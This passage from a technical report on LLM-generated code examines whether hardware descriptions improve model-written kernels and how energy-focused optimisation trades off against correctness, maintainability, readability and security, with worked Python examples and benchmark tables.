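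*KernelBench* tested hardware descriptions on GPU kernels, where the hardware matters much more. The prompt gave the GPU's type, memory size, bandwidth and speed, and defined its parts. This did not significantly change the kernels that Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote. DeepSeek-R1's output changed more. It tried to use the GPU's special matrix instructions on about half of the single-operation matrix multiplication tasks, but most of those kernels failed to compile. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 each produced one to three kernels per difficulty level that were at least twice as fast as those written without the description.

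Example kernels changed the models' code more than hardware specifications did. When given examples, o1 divided matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory on 77 percent of one group of matrix tasks, which made those kernels faster. But fewer of its kernels beat PyTorch overall, because code with more ambitious optimizations failed more often.

The third study, *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), used a system called ComPilot. A model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, suggests ways to reorder, split or parallelise the loops in a C program. The compiler applies them if they are safe, and the model then receives the resulting speed. The prompt normally includes the processor model, the number of cores and the cache sizes. Removing these hardware details made no significant difference across 150 test cases. Withholding all feedback on the suggestions, both whether the compiler had accepted them and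 how fast the result ran, lowered the average speedup from 2.66 to 2.01.

The study offers two explanations. Models may not know how to choose a block size from a cache size, or they may learn so much about the machine from the measurements that the description adds nothing. Apsan and colleagues' models received no measurements and still gained nothing from the description, which slightly favours the first explanation. DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts suggest that a model may instead know which feature to use but be unable to write working code for it. That could well have changed, as none of the three studies used a model from 2026. There seems to be no similar test of current models.

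A better test would give a model three versions of the same request: one without a hardware description, one that describes machine A and one that describes machine B. Running all the programs on both machines would show whether the A programs do best on A and the B programs on B. If both sets improve equally on both machines over the programs written without a description, the description has only led the model to write faster code in general. Training might help models use such details better. For this reason, *HPCTransCompile* (2025), a dataset for translating GPU code to run on ordinary processors, records the processor type, core count and cache sizes with its examples.

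### Revalidating a program on a new machine

A developer who moves a program to a new platform, or upgrades its compiler or interpreter, can check both its output and its savings as follows:

1. Record both platforms: processor, vector instructions, number of cores, memory, accelerator, operating system, and compiler or interpreter version. Otherwise, as with the three Python versions above, nobody can tell later which change made the difference.
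2. Search the code for details that belong to the old machine, such as AVX functions, a fixed number of threads, block sizes, or a list length at which the program changes method.
3. Recompile with the usual optimisation. If the program uses special instructions, compile a plain version as well.
4. Repeat the correctness tests with inputs that the model has not seen. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each input by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. In the experiment with ComPilot, when the model rewrote the C code itself, 17.6 percent of the rewrites that ran faster and had passed the original test gave wrong results on random inputs.
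5. Work out again how many repetitions make a measurement long enough. Apsan and colleagues chose this number separately for each problem and machine, aiming for three minutes. They also ran an empty program with the same test code, to show how much energy the test itself used.
6. Measure the tuned program, the plain version and the best standard library on the new machine, with the library's fast settings on.
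7. If the tuned program no longer wins, try new values for the details found in step 2. If that fails, give the model a profile from the new machine and ask for a revision.
8. Keep the plain version unless the tuned one clearly uses less energy, and store the result with the description from step 1.

For the pair-sum program with 10,000 numbers, step 6 would almost certainly confirm the choice of the lookup table on any machine with enough memory. For lists of about 150 numbers, step 7 would raise the switching point from 80 to about 240 on the machine with slower memory. That takes a few timing runs and no model calls.

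## Keeping the code's other qualities

A program can give the right output and use little energy but still be hard to read, risky to change or open to attack. Energy measurements and ordinary tests rarely reveal these problems, so a developer who steers a model toward efficiency has to check for them separately.

### What quality covers

The current edition of the standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides software quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability (which includes correctness), performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. arc42's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 25010*, defines performance efficiency as performance relative to the resources a product uses, so energy use falls under it.

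Readability is not one of the standard's nine qualities. Kadam treats it as part of maintainability, or ease of change, but *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) separates the two. A program can be clear line by line and still be hard to change, for example if it repeats one calculation in ten places. The review also separates security (defence against attackers) from robustness (tolerance of faults), which is close to reliability in the standard.

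Researchers and developers care about different code qualities. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and found that 34 percent of the work concerned security, 23 percent efficiency, 17 percent maintainability and 5 percent reliability. In their workshops with people from seven organisations, maintainability was the main worry. They suspect that researchers favour qualities that existing tools can measure.

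### A plain function and a tuned one

Here is the lookup-table solution to the pair-sum problem in Python, written plainly:

```python
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    seen = set()
    for number in numbers:
        partner = target - number
        if partner in seen:
            return partner, number
        seen.add(number)
    return None
```

The next version assumes that every number lies between 0 and 10,000. It replaces the table with an array that has one slot for each possible number:

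```python
def fp(a, t):
    s = bytearray(10001)
    for x in a:
        if s[t - x]:
            return t - x, x
        s[x] = 1
```

Suppose one array access takes 5 nanoseconds on the imaginary machine and a table operation takes 20. For 10,000 numbers with the match at the end, the tuned version uses 0.002 joules and the plain one uses 0.008. The tuned version also needs only 10 kilobytes for its array, and it avoids the security weakness of tables that place entries predictably, as Python's do for whole numbers.

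In exchange, the reviewer gets uninformative names and an undocumented limit of 10,000 on the input numbers. A larger number crashes the program. The worst fault produces no error, because Python counts a negative position back from the end of the array. If the list is 9951 and 150 and the target is 100, the function checks position −50, finds the mark left by 9951, and returns −50 and 150, although −50 is not in the list. Tests that use only small numbers and larger targets would miss this.

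Range checks, better names and a comment would repair most of the damage, but they would add lines and lose some of the speed. Other speedups are harder to maintain. For example, anyone who changes the Python planet simulation that compiles C code has to know both languages.

### How weak the measures are

A long-established score for ease of change is the Maintainability Index, which Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correctness*, give as

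MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171

with negative results set to 0. V grows with the number of symbols in the code and with how many of them differ, G is the number of decisions plus one, L is the number of lines, and C measures the share of comment lines. On one way of counting symbols, the plain function has V = 160, G = 3, L = 8 and C = 0, for a score of 64. The tuned function has V = 149, G = 3, L = 6 and C = 0, and scores 67. The index therefore ranks the tuned version as easier to maintain, mostly because it is two lines shorter. Kadam cites a case where effectively empty output scored 100.

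The other common measures have problems too:

| Quality | Usual measure | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of change | Warnings from an analyser, a program that checks source code against rules | One rule, about circular imports, produced at least 360 of the 414 to 423 recommendations per model that Sun and colleagues counted |
| Readability | Ratings by a language model | In one test, correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python |
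| Security | Warnings from an analyser | On the same programs, one tool (Bandit) flagged 28 to 46 percent and another (CodeQL) 9 to 17 percent |
| Security | Running real attacks on the program | Covers only the attacks that someone wrote |
| Reliability | Tests with faulty or extreme input | Few studies include them |

The readability and security figures come from Kadam, who also reports that CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code, so a program with no CodeQL warnings may still be unsafe.

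### Early evidence from NoFunEval

*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on editing existing code to improve one property: response time or resource use in Android apps, the running time of Python programs, maintainability, or security. GPT-4 could repair 90 percent of ordinary bugs in a related test. With the best of four prompts, its edits made the Python programs 2.4 times as fast, compared with 3.7 times for the reference edits, and scored 51 out of 100 on maintainability. The edits for speed often broke the program, which is hard to see from the scores because a broken edit was counted as no change.

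GPT-4 also struggled to recognise efficient code. When shown a slow and a fast version of the same program, it chose correctly in both possible orders for 16 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Always picking the same position would score zero, so the order probably influenced some of GPT-4's choices. By contrast, it identified the buggy one of two programs 96 percent of the time.

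Some of the low scores exaggerate the models' failure. The 51 resource-use tasks covered memory, bandwidth and energy, but nobody measured any of these. Each edit was scored on its similarity to a human's, so a different edit that worked equally well would score lower. All 27 models are now at least two years old, but the finding that specific hints helped most may still hold. Naming the relevant programming concepts, such as a library to use, was the best prompt in 99 of 135 combinations of model and property.

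### What survived the 2026 retest

Kadam tested ten techniques for improving code quality on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Three of the techniques were kinds of fine-tuning, which only the Gemma models could undergo. Kadam gave every technique the same number of model calls, which most earlier studies had not done. The baseline was best-of-N selection, which discarded programs that failed the examples in the prompt and kept the remaining one with the fewest analyser warnings.

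The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5. Every method used four calls except the single attempt. "Secure and working" is the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests, and the efficiency score ranks programs by the number of processor instructions they execute.

| Technique | HumanEval+ solved (%) | New contest problems solved (%) | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Readability and maintainability rating (1–5) | Secure and working (%) | Efficiency score |
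|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 96.4 | 69.8 | 21.4 | 4.30 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Instruction naming the quality | 99.1 | 68.7 | 20.0 | 4.42 | 66.9 | 79.9 |
| Plan before coding | 91.4 | 69.8 | 18.7 | 4.59 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
| Analyser warnings fed back | 90.2 | 72.2 | 7.8 | 4.53 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| Self-critique | 89.5 | 67.9 | 20.5 | 4.31 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Second model role as reviewer | 95.8 | 65.9 | 17.8 | 4.47 | 73.2 | 78.9 |
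| Retrieved guidelines and examples | 89.8 | 72.7 | 17.3 | 4.52 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| Best of four | 98.1 | 68.0 | 15.3 | 4.73 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Margin of error (±) | 1.4 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Most techniques produced fewer warnings than a single attempt, but much of that gain came from making four model calls instead of one. Best-of-N matched or beat prompting, planning, self-critique, a reviewer and retrieval on measures not used for selection, in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons with each technique. With only one call, an instruction to write good code increased warnings on all four models and made the code 9 to 14 percent longer.

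Feeding the analyser's warnings back to the models cut the number of warnings by more than 60 percent on every model, but a language model rated the resulting code below the best-of-four code every time. The feedback also lowered HumanEval+ scores on three models, even though each revision had to pass the prompt's examples. On contest problems newer than every model, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam gives two possible reasons for this difference, which can't be told apart from these data. The models may have seen HumanEval+ in training, or scores near 96 percent may have had little room to rise.

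### Whether one quality harmed another

The instruction naming the desired quality lowered the efficiency score from 78.1 to 68.9 on the larger Gemma model and from 79.4 to 75.0 on gpt-oss-120b. Both drops exceed the margin of error, and best-of-four without the instruction did better on both models, so the wording probably caused them.

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. On its main target, one beat best-of-N by more than the margin of error, where about two would be expected to by chance, and 22 did worse. Of the 66 techniques, 22 aimed at efficiency. All of these beat a single attempt on EffiBench's running times, but only 9 improved the instruction count. The other 44 aimed at security or readability, and only 2 of them made programs run faster. Among the 29 security techniques, 23 produced fewer analyser detections than best-of-N, but only 6 produced a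 larger share of code that was both secure and working.

The wider literature offers little evidence about harm to other qualities, because only 70 of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed measured any quality besides their target. Sun and colleagues had three models rewrite 17 working fixes to real software, asking them to improve one quality each time. When GPT-4o was asked for speed, all ten rewrites that still worked ran faster, while memory use in at least eight rose from between 21 and 111 megabytes to between 168 and 223. Changed test conditions probably explain much of this apparent trade-off, because running times fell about as much when the request was for lower memory use or easier maintenance. In one case, the time dropped from 39 seconds to 14 under all three requests. The evidence for lost correctness is stronger. Only 2 of GPT-4o's 17 fixes still worked after a request for better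 security, though a neutral request to rewrite the code might have broken some too.

Kadam's retest also has limits. It measured instructions and time, not joules. Kadam and colleagues at the same company did the human check of the automated ratings. Matching the number of calls does not equalize inference energy, because some calls produce much longer answers. Choosing a better model also mattered more than most techniques did. On a single attempt, gpt-oss-120b produced secure, working code 45 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Opus.

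### Asking for several qualities at once

One objection to quality-aware prompting is that a list of requirements confuses the model, and some results seem to support this. Zheng and colleagues asked models to meet two to five requirements at once, drawn from naming style, code length, comments, number of functions and efficiency. With five, the share of programs that were correct and met every requirement fell close to zero for almost all models.

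That fall does not by itself show that the model is confused. If a model meets each requirement 60 percent of the time, and the requirements are independent, it will meet two of them 36 percent of the time and all five 8 percent of the time. A fair test has to compare the success rate on the combined requirements with the rate expected from the separate results.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, made such a comparison on 164 problems, but combined an output format, an expert role and urgent wording rather than quality requests. If the format alone lowers the score by 2 points and the role alone raises it by 1, the predicted effect of using both is a loss of 1 point. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini typically did 3 to 12 points worse than predicted. The GPT-4.1 models did not show this extra loss, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better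 when it had to use a structured format. Instructions can therefore interfere with each other, but this depends on the model. All five models tested were released in 2024 or 2025.

Whether a request conflicts with a model's habits may matter more than how many requests there are. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed instructions more than 99 percent of the time when these matched their usual code, and clearly less often when they went against it. Instructions to use something also seemed easier to follow than instructions to avoid something, so "use a table" is a safer request than "do not compare every pair". No study here asked current models for low energy use, readability and security separately and together, so the objection remains open for the combination that matters most. A developer can avoid the risk by asking for one or two qualities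 and checking the others afterwards.

### Setting minimum levels first

Adding all the qualities into one score would let speed make up for a wrong answer, as it did in training when the reward added speed to correctness. A safer method treats correctness and security as conditions:

1. Set the minimum levels before looking at any energy reading. For correctness, this means passing every test, including extreme inputs. For security, it means withstanding a set of attacks, since a low warning count proves little.
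2. Discard every program that misses a level, however efficient it is.
3. Compare the energy use of the rest, and treat differences within the margin of error as ties.
4. Drop any program that another one beats on every count, meaning that the other is at least as good on each quality and clearly better on at least one.
5. If several programs remain, decide which quality matters most for this use.

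Suppose that, at minimum, a solution to the pair-sum problem must pass every test and take at most 100 milliseconds on any list of 10,000 numbers, including one arranged by an attacker. The figures below are invented, and line count is a rough measure of the effort of reading and maintaining the code.

| Program | Passes every test | Worst time under attack (ms) | Joules per normal run | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
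| All pairs | Yes | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Plain table | Yes | 500 | 0.008 | 8 |
| Table with a secret rule for placing numbers | Yes | 0.5 | 0.010 | 12 |
| Hand-written table with a secret rule | Yes | 0.6 | 0.012 | 30 |
| Array without checks | No | Crashes | 0.002 | 6 |
| Array with checks, using the secret-rule table for other numbers | Yes | 0.5 | 0.003 | 20 |

The unchecked array and the plain table are eliminated first, although they use less energy than most of the others. The hand-written table is eliminated next, because the shorter secret-rule table is faster under attack, uses less energy and has fewer lines. Choosing between those two doesn't require deciding which of these qualities matters most.

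Three programs remain, and none beats another on both code length and energy use. All pairs has the fewest lines, the checked array uses the least energy, and the secret-rule table falls between them on both. If a web service calls the function ten times a second, replacing all pairs with the secret-rule table saves about 87 kilowatt-hours a year and adds six lines. Replacing the table with the checked array saves another 0.6 kilowatt-hours a year and adds eight more lines. Most teams would probably stop at the table, but a service that makes ten million calls a second would save 600,000 kilowatt-hours a year with the array. The choice of minimum levels also affects which programs remain, since a limit of 10 milliseconds under attack would have removed all pairs as well.
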